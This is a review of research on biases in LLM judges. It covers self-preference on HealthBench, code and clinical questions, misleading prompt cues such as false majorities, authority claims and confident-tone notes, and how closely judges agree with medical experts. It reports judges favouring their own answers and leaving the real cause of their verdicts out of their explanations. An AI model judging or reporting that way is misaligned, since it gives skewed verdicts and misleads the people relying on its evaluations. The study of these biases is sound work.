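If judges rely on their own taste when criteria are vague, self-preference should be strongest on the vaguest criteria. HealthBench labels its criteria, so this can be tested within one benchmark. Pombal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 212,000 marks from 400 conversations to see which labels were associated with a larger gap between a judge's errors on its own replies and its errors on other models' replies.

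Self-preference was strongest on criteria about communication. Having written a reply raised a judge's odds of overrating it by a factor 6.5 times as large on these criteria as on criteria with no theme, though this estimate is very uncertain (interval about 1.1 to 38). The same ratio was about 2.1 for both emergency referrals and global health, and 1.5 for complex responses. Self-preference was also slightly stronger on criteria that deduct points, such as "is overly verbose", than on those that add points, with a ratio of 1.08.

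These themes describe what the conversation is about. HealthBench also labels each criterion by the quality it assesses, such as accuracy, completeness or communication quality, and self-preference didn't clearly vary with these labels. Communication quality is probably the vaguest of them, so this is evidence against the idea that vague criteria cause self-preference. The results for the themes support that idea, so the evidence overall is inconclusive.

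### What a panel of judges changes

A panel should reduce self-preference, because each judge casts only one of the votes on its own replies. Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges, one from each model family, including GPT-5 from OpenAI. On code, the panel's ratio for GPT-5's replies was 4.18, down from 20.15 when GPT-5 judged alone. The ratio for Claude 4.5 Sonnet's replies fell from 1.78 to 1.29, and the ratios for the Gemma and Llama members fell below 1. Only the Qwen member's ratio did not fall.

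On instruction following, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but this change was not statistically clear, and neither was any other member's. HealthBench doesn't allow the same test because its reference is already a panel's vote.

Panels work less well when their members make the same mistakes. On some criteria, all 12 models' replies failed, so the only correct mark was "not met". On those criteria, the five judges agreed more than chance would predict, which means they tended to wrongly pass the same replies.

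It is less clear how to choose the members. Pombal and colleagues recommend accurate judges, based on an analysis of 2,497 possible panels. But the analysis relates a panel's make-up to the average of its members' individual ratios, when it should use the ratio of the panel's joint vote. Panels with more accurate members also had higher ratios, so the analysis does not support the recommendation.

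Four of the panel's five members are not GPT models, yet the panel still wrongly passed GPT-5's faulty programs 4.18 times as often as other models' faulty programs. GPT-5's bugs are probably harder to spot. If so, part of its own ratio of 20 comes from that difficulty rather than from self-preference.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

To separate self-preference from difficulty, Pombal and colleagues compared how GPT-5 judged its own failures and another model's, keeping only the tests that both models had failed. On code, GPT-5's ratio was then 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. On medical advice it was between 1.3 and 1.5. GPT-5's bias on code is therefore smaller than a ratio of 20 but still large, although its bugs could be subtler than the other models' even on the same tests.

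Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, made a similar control the centre of their study. They repeated four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with 16 models and nine datasets. For each question on which the judge's own answer should have lost, they found another model whose answer should also have lost to the same opponent. Then they put that answer in place of the judge's own and asked the judge to compare again. The excess preference on each question is

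$$\text{excess} = P(\text{own}) - P(\text{other})$$

where $P(\text{own})$ is the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer, $P(\text{other})$ is the probability that it votes for the other model's losing answer, and both answers face the same better one. If the judge is only confused by the question, the two probabilities should be about equal and the excess should be near zero.

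On maths, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 54% and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of 34%, so only the 20-point difference is evidence of self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 33% of the time, which would have looked like self-preference without the same comparison, but it voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often, at 38%.

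The next table groups the results by dataset. The averages are arithmetic from the paper's full results.

| Dataset | Reference verdict | Judges tested | Average excess in points | Judges with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | Answer key | 11 | 2.0 | 2 |
| MBPP+ (code) | Program tests | 11 | 4.4 | 7 |
| MMLU (factual questions) | Answer key | 11 | 6.9 | 7 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | Answer key | 3 | −2.5 | 1 |
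| AlpacaEval (general requests) | Vote of three models | 8 | 6.6 | 5 |
| WMT19 (translation) | Vote of three models | 3 | 4.8 | 3 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | Vote of three models | 3 | 11.0 | 3 |
| CNN/DailyMail and XSum (news summaries) | GPT-5 | 2 on each | −20.7 | 0 |

On the checkable datasets, 17 of 36 results remained significant. On the open-ended ones, 11 of 18 did, or 11 of 14 excluding the news summaries.

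The summaries are a poor test of self-preference. Their judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, preferred other models' losing summaries to their own by about 20 points. But the replacements for GPT-4's losing summaries came from much newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's even though they also lost.

The remaining comparison is not fair either, because different judges took part in each dataset. Three judges appear on maths, factual questions and code as well as on general requests, translation and truthfulness. Their average excess over each group of three datasets, again by arithmetic, is as follows:

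| Judge | Three checkable datasets | Three open-ended datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −2.5 | 14.4 |

Two of the three judges showed self-preference only on the open-ended tasks, and the judge with the least self-preference on checkable tasks had the most on open-ended ones. This suggests that self-preference is greater on open-ended tasks, the opposite of what GPT-5's ratios suggested. It is also another reason to doubt that a ranking of judges on checkable tasks holds on open-ended ones, though three small and fairly old models can't establish much.

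The control is also weaker on open-ended tasks. Unlike two wrong answers to a maths problem, two essays that lose to a third may lose by very different margins, so a judge that prefers its own losing essay may be right that it is the better of the two. The reference verdict on those tasks also comes from other models. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest human labels for future work.

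### What the figures of 51% and 89.6% mean

Most of the measured self-preference disappeared after the control, but a reader could conclude the opposite from the paper's abstract. It states that only 51% of examples from earlier findings remain significant and that they cover 89.6% of self-preference.

The 51% refers to combinations of a judge and a dataset, of which 28 of 54 remained significant by a count of the full results. The 89.6% is the average proportional drop in measured self-preference once the control was applied, and it matches the average over the 50 combinations outside the news summaries. The paper's conclusion is clearer, stating that only 10.4% of self-preference exceeds the control.

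Even the 10.4% average can mislead, because it includes judges whose excess was negative. Among the 28 significant combinations, about a quarter of the original figure remained, or ten points on average. Self-preference ranges from undetectable in some judges to substantial in others.

These judges tend to be the larger ones. Among Qwen2.5 models on factual questions, the excess rose steadily from 2.8 points for the model with 3 billion parameters to 19.3 for the one with 72 billion. On general requests, it was about zero or slightly negative for the three smallest Qwen2.5 models and rose to 11.9 points for the one with 32 billion. So the tendency of larger models to favour their own answers more, which Chen and colleagues reported on checkable tasks, remains after the control and also appears on an open-ended task.

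Chen and colleagues proposed having judges reason at length before giving a verdict, after finding that this made them favour their own wrong answers less. Other studies have not consistently found this benefit. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's excess on maths from 9.4 to 18.9 points but removed it on factual questions. Pombal and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not reduce self-preference in GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet on IFEval.

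### Current models on clinical questions

The judges in the studies discussed so far are all at least a generation old. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked an online clinical service. Each model then saw all eight answers to each question, in random order and without the models' names, scored them on five criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them.

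Their main measure of self-preference is the average rank that the seven outside judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the outside judges rank an answer 4.5 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's self-preference is 1.5 places. Writing good answers doesn't raise a model's score, because both ranks are for the same answer.

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than outside judges did, out of a possible seven. All eight judges favoured themselves.

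| Judge | Self-preference in places |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 |

As with GPT-5 on HealthBench, an OpenAI model comes first. But the Claude models also clearly favoured themselves here, while the two Claude judges on HealthBench had ratios below 1. The change of models may explain this difference, but so may the format. A judge that ranks eight answers compares its own answer with other models' answers, and on IFEval Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two replies than when they marked criteria one at a time.

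Even within the clinical study, the self-preference result depends on whether the judge's verdicts are read as scores or ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen if a judge is strict with every answer but less strict with its own, so that its preference appears in the ranks but not in the raw scores.

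Ansari and colleagues tried two changes to the set-up. When the judges ranked answers on overall quality, without the five criteria, average self-preference was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. When the judges could see which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on 200 questions, so hiding the names did not reduce it.

The judges may be responding to a familiar style. Judges from the same family ranked the family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. If this and the 1.22 are both simple averages, judges ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and their sibling model's answers about 1.2 places higher. The preference for a sibling's answers is almost as strong, which fits a preference for a shared style better than a preference for their own answers alone.

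Longer answers generally ranked higher, by 1.31 places for each doubling of length, though they may also have been more complete. The effect of length on self-preference was inconsistent. Judges favoured their own answers less when those answers were longer than usual, by 0.54 places for each doubling. But in 200 simulated consultations, where the same models played the doctor, judges favoured their own conversations more when they were longer. Pombal and colleagues also found more self-preference on longer outputs, with a strong effect on code and a slight one on medical advice.

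Self-preference was lower overall in the consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and the number of turns made no clear difference. The medical specialty of the question made no clear difference either. Average self-preference ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, a much narrower range than between judges.

All of these figures compare judges with other judges. Until physicians finish their blinded review of the answers, nobody can tell how much of the 2.94 places comes from GPT-5.6 Sol overrating its own answers and how much from the other seven judges underrating them.

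## Misleading cues on code, factual and preference tasks

Self-preference is hard to isolate because a judge's own answers differ from other models' answers in content as well as authorship. Many other biases are easier to test because an experimenter can add a cue, such as a false claim that most people prefer the worse answer, without changing either answer.

### Changed verdicts and lost accuracy

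Comparing a judge's verdicts with and without the cue gives the share of verdicts that changed and, if there is a reference verdict, the accuracy lost. Suppose that adding the cue turns a share $r$ of all verdicts from right to wrong, a share $w$ from wrong to right, and a share $s$ from one wrong answer to another. Then

$$\text{changed} = r + w + s \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy lost} = r - w$$

If 20% of verdicts go from right to wrong and 18% go from wrong to right, 38% have changed but accuracy has fallen by only two percentage points. Random error changes verdicts in both directions, whereas a cue that points to the wrong answer should mainly turn right verdicts into wrong ones. Repeating the unaltered prompt shows how many verdicts change at random. The cue should point to the right answer half the time, because otherwise a judge that always follows it will appear very accurate or very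 inaccurate.

### One-line notes about code

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the usual test material for code. It has 5,352 pairs of answers, built from programming-contest problems. In code generation and code repair, one program passes every unit test and the other fails at least one. In test generation, the judge reads two proposed tests, each an input with an expected output, and must pick the one whose expected output is correct. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers, so the mistakes are often subtle.

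Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges and found that swapping the order of the two answers could substantially change their accuracy. The judges also did better when they saw a model's comments and reasoning along with its code. The text around a program can therefore help a judge assess it, so preferring a well-explained program isn't necessarily a bias.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, avoided this problem by leaving the answers unchanged and adding a short note about them to the prompt. One note describes the first answer's tone as confident and the second's as hesitant. The table shows how such notes affected Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model specialised in code, on code generation. The last column is calculated from the other two.

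| Note about the first answer | Accuracy, right answer first | Accuracy, right answer second | Verdicts for the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 58% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 92% |
| Refined version of the other answer | 86.9% | 16.8% | 85% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 77% |
| Written by a well-known model | 66.1% | 38.7% | 64% |
| In a style that 90% of developers prefer | 58.3% | 47.2% | 56% |
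| Longer and more detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 29% |

The note about tone raised accuracy by 32 points when the right answer came first and cut it by 36 when the right answer came second. Averaged over both orders, accuracy was 53% without a note and 51% with this one, so the judge didn't get better at spotting bugs. It was close to guessing in both cases, so it detected almost no difference in quality between the answers, and the note could determine most verdicts.

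Zhao and colleagues also repeated the same prompts, which few studies of cues do. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 59% of the code-generation pairs without a note and on 86% with the note about tone. But a judge that chose at random, with a 92% chance of picking the first answer each time, would repeat its verdict on 85% of pairs ($0.92^2 + 0.08^2$), so following the note explains nearly all of the consistency.

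Two notes made the judge less likely to favour the answer they described. The claim about developers' preferences had only a slight effect, but calling an answer longer and more detailed halved the share of verdicts in its favour. The answers were the same length as before, so this doesn't mean that the judge dislikes long answers.

The evidence from the other two judges is weaker. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, shifted in the same directions but less. With the note about tone, it chose the first answer in 55% of its verdicts, up from 46%. But it gave a usable verdict on only 44% of items, and the accuracy figures leave out the rest.

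The results for the third judge, which the paper calls only GPT, have a more serious problem. On code generation, GPT's published overall accuracy is exactly 12.48 points above Qwen3-4B's, both without a note and with each of the 11 notes. In each of the other columns, GPT's figure is also Qwen3-4B's plus a fixed amount, which varies by column, except that it is exactly 97.5% wherever that sum would be higher. Two judges tested separately would not differ by such constant amounts. Unless there is some other explanation, the GPT figures are not independent evidence, and the paper's claim that notes also sway a strong commercial judge is unsupported.

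### Judges that reject correct code

A prompt can also bias a judge through what it asks the judge to write. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether programs met their requirements. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The shortest of their three prompts asked only for a yes or no. The next also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked any judge that answered "no" to explain the fault and then correct the program.

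The models often rejected correct programs, and they made more mistakes when the prompt asked for explanations and corrections, although people often ask for explanations to get more careful verdicts. The longest prompt asks for the verdict first, so writing the explanation can't have changed the verdict unless the model reasoned privately beforehand. Asking for a correction may suggest to the model that the program is wrong.

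Jin and Chen included the buggy versions because a judge that rejects more programs of every kind will also catch more bugs. They tested only code, so it is unknown whether asking for criticism makes judges harsher on essays. It easily could, because a judge can always find something to criticise in an essay, and no test can show that the criticism is mistaken.

### Preference data and factual questions

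*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of preference and factual tasks. It tested five judges, all now old: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version built on Llama (R1-70B). The judges had to choose the better of two responses on four preference datasets, and the correct answer from ten options on four sets of factual exam questions, in maths, chemistry, history and psychology. Each dataset had 100 items.

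The false-majority prompt stated that 90% of people believed a wrong answer was better, and the false-authority prompt linked a wrong answer to an expert or a reference book. The next table shows arithmetic averages of the published results over all five judges and the four datasets of each kind. The paper does not report these averages.

| Cue and data | Change in accuracy, in points | Verdicts changed |
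|---|---|---|
| False majority, preference | −25 | 28% |
| False majority, factual | −2 | 25% |
| False authority, preference | +2 | 10% |
| False authority, factual | −15 | 40% |

The false majority changed verdicts about equally often on factual and preference data, but it lowered accuracy only on preference data. Because preference items have two options, the formulas above imply that about 26% of all verdicts on them went from right to wrong and less than 2% from wrong to right. On factual questions, the changes mostly cancelled out or went from one wrong option to another.

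The bias appears to transfer when measured by stability, but not when measured by accuracy. Accuracy is the better evidence because the cue always pointed to a wrong answer. Many of the changed verdicts on factual questions were probably guesses that came out differently the second time. Judges changed 41% of their verdicts in chemistry, where they were right only half the time without the cue, but 11% in psychology, where they were right 79% of the time.

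Reruns without a cue would show how much of this change is noise, but Wang and colleagues didn't report how often verdicts changed without one. They ran everything three times, at a setting that makes a model's output vary, and published only the averages. On code, even Qwen3-4B changed its verdict on 9% to 29% of unaltered pairs, depending on the task, so a 25% rate of change could be mostly noise.

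The other two cues also had different effects on the two kinds of data:

- An irrelevant sentence, such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend", hurt the answer it mentioned on preference data. Judges were about 15 points more accurate when the sentence was about the wrong answer than when it was about the right one. On factual questions, the difference was about one point.
- Position bias even reversed direction. DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate on every preference dataset when the right answer came second, by 20 to 54 points. On every factual dataset, it was more accurate when the right answer came first than when it came last, by 7 to 20 points.

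### How far to trust the individual figures

Baseline accuracy, measured without any cue, varied between experiments on the same dataset, although it should have been about the same. GPT-4o's baseline on the preference dataset Emerton-DPO was 66% in the authority experiment and 80% in the experiment with irrelevant sentences. R1-70B's baseline on psychology questions was 75% in one experiment and about 9% in another, roughly what guessing among ten options would give.

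This variation probably explains an odd result on Emerton-DPO, where attaching a reference to the worse answer raised average accuracy by eight points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reference prompted judges to check the answer more carefully. But accuracy without the cue was unusually low in that experiment, at 66%, compared with 69% to 75% in the other three. Measured against the average of those three, the gain is only about two points.

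Some figures are also inconsistent with each other. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of verdicts that changed, yet Llama 3.3's accuracy reportedly fell 30 points on one dataset when only 23% of its verdicts changed. Individual figures in these tables are therefore not very reliable. The main contrast for the majority cue is more reliable because it appears in all five judges.

| Judge | False majority, preference | False majority, factual | False authority, factual |
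|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −20.5 | −2.3 | −11.3 |
| R1-70B | −27.8 | −3.0 | −19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −3.3 | −22.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −36.5 | +0.5 | −13.8 |

These are changes in accuracy in points, again calculated by arithmetic. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 lost the least accuracy both to a false majority on preference data and to a false authority on factual questions. This is slight evidence that the same judges are robust on different tasks. Wang and colleagues say reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to a false majority, but on preference data R1 lost less than DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70B lost less than Llama 3.3.

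### Options, wording and labels

Besides having definite answers, the factual questions had ten options, while the preference items had two. A weak cue may be enough to change a judge's choice between two similar responses, but on an exam question it has to outweigh a correct answer that may stand out clearly. The number of options can't be the whole explanation, though, since the false authority had more effect on the questions with ten.

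The authority cue also took different forms, judging by the paper's examples. On the preference item, the cue is a book title in brackets after one of two answers, both of which name the same Rolling Stones song. On the factual question, the prompt gives an answer and attributes it to a renowned Harvard historian. A direct statement from a named expert should be more persuasive than a book title on any task, so the authority results are weak evidence of whether the bias is stronger on factual questions.

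It is also unclear how open-ended the preference data are. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues describe Py-DPO as programming solutions of varying quality, which makes it a code dataset, and Truthy-DPO as responses evaluated for factual accuracy. They don't mention any tests of the Py-DPO programs. They describe all four datasets as human-labelled, but in the appendix they say this only of Emerton-DPO, and that dataset's full name ends in "judge", which may mean that a model helped to label it. If models supplied the labels, "accuracy" is partly agreement with another model.

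This overlap allows a fairer comparison, because all four datasets have two options per item.

| Preference dataset | Content | Accuracy without the cue | Points lost to a false majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | Diverse tasks | 73% | 38 |
| Orca-DPO | Answers to academic questions | 72% | 25 |
| Py-DPO | Programs | 76% | 19 |
| Truthy-DPO | Factual accuracy | 64% | 17 |

The average loss is 32 points on the first two datasets and 18 on the other two. The false majority still causes a larger loss on the more open-ended data, but the difference is much smaller than the original 25 points against 2. Much of that original difference may therefore come from the exam format.

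Comparing Emerton-DPO with Py-DPO roughly tests whether small gaps in quality explain the effect. Judges were about equally accurate on both without the cue, so under this explanation an equally strong cue should have lowered accuracy by about the same amount on each. It lowered accuracy twice as much on Emerton-DPO, which suggests that something besides the judge's ability to tell the answers apart matters. The evidence is weak, though, because a judge can also score 73% by being sure of its verdicts and disagreeing with bad labels.

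Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the biases with extra instructions, and their results give another reason to vary whether the cue favors the right or the wrong answer. On Truthy-DPO, five worked examples raised the judges' accuracy under a false majority from 47% to 74%, ten points above their accuracy with no cue. But the majority was wrong in every test item and in the example the paper prints, so a judge could have improved simply by learning to reject the majority's choice. On chemistry, the worked examples raised average accuracy by only four points.

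### Expert labels on explanations and stories

*The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) used the same format and cues on two open-ended tasks. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better text in each of 100 pairs of long answers to questions from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations, and 100 pairs of creative texts from LitBench. The prompt labelled the texts as the work of an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source, or dated them to 1950 or 2025.

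Both judges favoured texts labelled as new. They also favoured experts over other humans, humans over language models, and language models over unknown sources. The effects were larger for GPT-4o, and larger on creative writing than on explanations.

That last result is striking because the labels are easier to justify on explanations. An explanation really written in 1950 might be out of date, and one really written by an expert might be more reliable, but a story isn't worse for being old. The result could arise because the paired stories were closer in quality, and so harder to rank, than the paired explanations. The labels may also affect judgments of taste more than judgments of fact. Both tasks are open-ended, so the study can't show whether the same labels would have less effect on code.

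The judges almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations. They cited the content of the texts instead, so an evaluator who read only the explanations would have missed the bias. A reasoning model's intermediate text can reveal more. Wang and colleagues print a summary of one case in which the judge finds the same facts in both answers. It then mentions that 90% of people preferred the first answer, suggests that it may have missed something, and gives reasons to agree with them.

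### Twelve cues on human preference data

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more cues on a dataset that does have human labels. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, takes pairs of responses from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of human preferences. For most cues, they had a language model rewrite both responses, removing a feature such as a citation from the better one and adding it to the worse one. To test a false majority or a change of position, they left the responses unchanged.

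The benchmark measures the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. The table gives this share for six of the 18 judges and four of the 12 cues.

| Judge | Length | Position | False majority | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 9.6% | 19.5% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 25.4% | 22.6% | 5.8% |
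| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 45.8% | 21.7% | 12.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 52.8% | 43.6% | 28.2% |

All six judges changed more correct verdicts in response to a false majority than to an authority, as Wang and colleagues also found on preference data. But authority had the larger effect on three of the four judges trained specifically for judging.

These shares include random changes. A judge that guessed would change half of its correct verdicts on a second run with no cue, so the figures for weak judges overstate their bias. Zhou and colleagues also counted changes from wrong to right. Over all 12 cues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 of 4,504 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, which works out to a loss of only two points of accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a loss of 21.5 points.

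One step in building the benchmark may have made judges look more robust than they are. After the rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each pair again, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which it still agreed with the human label. This removed pairs in which the rewriting changed which response was better, but it also removed pairs in which the cue misled Gemini, which are the pairs most likely to mislead other judges.

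The benchmark also gives clearer evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much a cue matters. Seven of its 18 judges are reward models, which output a score instead of writing a verdict. Two of these, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, were each right on 83% of the original pairs. With the cues added, the Skywork model changed 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other model changed 23.3%. However, this compares different judges on the same data, and the published rates pool all kinds of instruction, so they can't show whether the same judge is more easily misled on open-ended tasks.

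### Which cues carry over

Most of the cues tested on both kinds of task affected judges on both. No study shows an effect of similar size on the two kinds, and the sizes clearly differ for the false majority and the irrelevant sentence.

| Cue | Checkable tasks | Preference and open-ended tasks | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False majority | Little loss on exam questions; slight push away from the favoured program | Strong pull towards the favoured answer | Contradicted for size and, on code, for direction |
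| Authority or expert | Strong pull on code and exam questions | Expert labels attract judges; added citations have a weaker effect | Shown for existence; no fair test of size |
| Position | Present on code and exam questions | Present | Shown for existence; contradicted for direction in DeepSeek-V3 |
| Irrelevant sentence | About one point on exam questions | About 15 points | Contradicted for size |
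| Confident tone | Strong pull on code, from a note about the answer | Some pull, from rewritten answers | Shown for existence; no fair test of size |
| Length | Only a note that called the answer longer | Strong pull towards longer answers | Untested |
| Claimed date | Not tested | Pull towards newer texts | Untested |
| Request for explanations and corrections | More mistakes on code | Not tested | Untested |

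The "contradicted" entries are provisional. For the false majority and the irrelevant sentence, they rest mainly on comparing tasks with two options to tasks with ten. The reversal on code comes from small judges and a different wording. A fair test would give the same judges the same cue on pairs of tested programs and on pairs of essays with human labels, and would repeat the unaltered prompts. Until then, evaluators need to test a cue on essays directly to know how it affects a judge there.

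## How closely judges match experts in medicine, law and research

An experiment with a cue can show that an irrelevant feature changes a judge's verdict, but not whether the verdict depends on what matters. A judge of medical advice might be unaffected by length, position and false majorities and still approve an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. Comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts could reveal this even if nobody had thought to test for it. The comparison could also reveal that a judge is too lenient with every answer, which a cue experiment can't show because the leniency is the same with and without the cue.

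Comparisons with experts show that a judge and an expert differ, but not why, and they miss any bias that the two share. They still matter because, as *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* points out, hospital governance bodies may consult judges' scores when they choose a model. Those choices are sound only if the judge agrees with experts under the conditions of intended use.

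### Correlation, exact agreement and average score

Most studies use one of three measures. Correlation is high when the judge and the expert rank the answers similarly. Exact agreement is the share of answers that both score the same. The difference in average score shows whether the judge is lenient or harsh overall.

Exact agreement and correlation can favor different judges. Suppose an expert scores ten answers from 1 to 5, giving nine safe answers a 4 and one unsafe answer a 2. One judge scores every answer a point lower than the expert, so its scores correlate perfectly with the expert's but never match them. Another judge gives the unsafe answer a 4 and one of the safe answers a 2. It matches the expert on eight of the ten answers, but its scores have a slightly negative correlation with the expert's.

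| Judge | Correlation | Exact agreement | Average score (expert: 3.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point lower on every answer | 1.00 | 0% | 2.8 |
| Misses the unsafe answer | −0.11 | 80% | 3.8 |

The first judge's scores never match the expert's, but adding one point to each would make them all match. The second judge agrees with the expert on 80% of the answers and gives the same average score, but it fails at the task that required an expert.

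Correlation and exact agreement also differ in real results. *M-GATE* (2026) is a benchmark in which three LLM judges grade English text on a five-point scale after it has been translated into another language and back. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.83 with one another, but they matched exactly only 59% of the time and were within one point of each other 92% of the time.

Averages can hide even more disagreement. On the Thai bar-exam essay that divided its examiners, the examiners' average mark was 5.3 and the LLM judges' average was 5.7, but every judge's mark differed from every examiner's by at least one point.

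### The range of results in medicine

Medicine has by far the most comparisons between LLM judges and experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026 and summarised the three measures of agreement that those studies reported most often.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
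| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Li and colleagues describe this as moderate to strong alignment. They don't combine the figures into one estimate because the studies differ in task, judge, rubric and reference, and any of these could cause the variation. The figures may also be too favourable if researchers are less likely to publish results for judges that performed poorly. But many of the judges are old, and newer models may do better. The most common judge was GPT-4o, used in 34 of the studies.

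How closely a judge appears to match experts can depend heavily on the choice of measure and reference. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Agreeing with at least one expert is easy when the experts disagree, because more than one verdict then counts as correct.

In another study, DeepSeek-V3 agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.59. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to one category being much more common than the others, which makes chance agreement more likely. However, the two figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, and two equally common categories would produce 50%, so the categories need not have been unbalanced.

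Labels can be strongly imbalanced in practice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports an English-language result where judges gave the same label 99.8% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 99.6% agreement, so their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.40. If nearly every answer is acceptable, two judges that approve everything will agree almost perfectly and miss every bad answer.

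### Whether subjectivity explains the low values

The lowest correlations seem to support the idea that judges do worse on subjective tasks. When GPT-4o scored a set of counselling responses on five aspects of safety, its scores had a correlation of only 0.483 with expert scores. Li and colleagues write that the lowest correlations come mainly from open-ended counselling and from clinical text scored on several dimensions.

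But the top of the range includes a task that is hardly more objective than counselling. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.938 on a rubric for psychosocial safety, which covers emotional and social harm. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.483 for counselling, because the judges were different models. The 0.938 is also the result for one of its rubric's five dimensions, while the 0.483 covers responses rated on all five dimensions of the counselling rubric.

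The answers themselves may explain some of the contrast too. If experts score quality exactly and the judge adds random error, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of quality among the answers and $e$ is the standard deviation of the judge's error. With an error of 1, the correlation is 0.45 if the spread in quality is 0.5, and 0.89 if the spread is 2. The same judge, making errors of the same size, could therefore land near the bottom of the review's range or near the top. A test set with some obviously harmful replies will make a judge look much better than a set of competent replies from good models.

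Raw agreement isn't closely related to how subjective the task is either. It is fairly low for counselling responses, at 0.73, and high for checks of individual facts in hospital records, at 0.89. But the lowest figure, 0.66, comes from a task with fairly definite answers, in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a biomedical term matched a concept correctly, too broadly, too narrowly or not at all. Having four labels makes raw agreement harder to reach without making the task subjective.

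A better test is to compare criteria within one study, where the judge, the answers and the experts stay the same. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* did this with 640 answers to patients' questions about eye conditions. The judge's kappa with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.79 on both accuracy and empathy, but 0.44 on completeness. Empathy is surely the most subjective of the three, but it may be easy to judge because an empathetic answer contains visible signs, such as a sentence that acknowledges the patient's worry. To judge completeness, the model has to know what the answer should have contained.

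*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Agreement between the judges' majority vote and the human consensus ranged from a kappa of 0.34 on "Embellishes" to 0.97 on "No Referral". Deciding whether a reply embellishes a delusion takes more interpretation than checking whether it refers the user to help.

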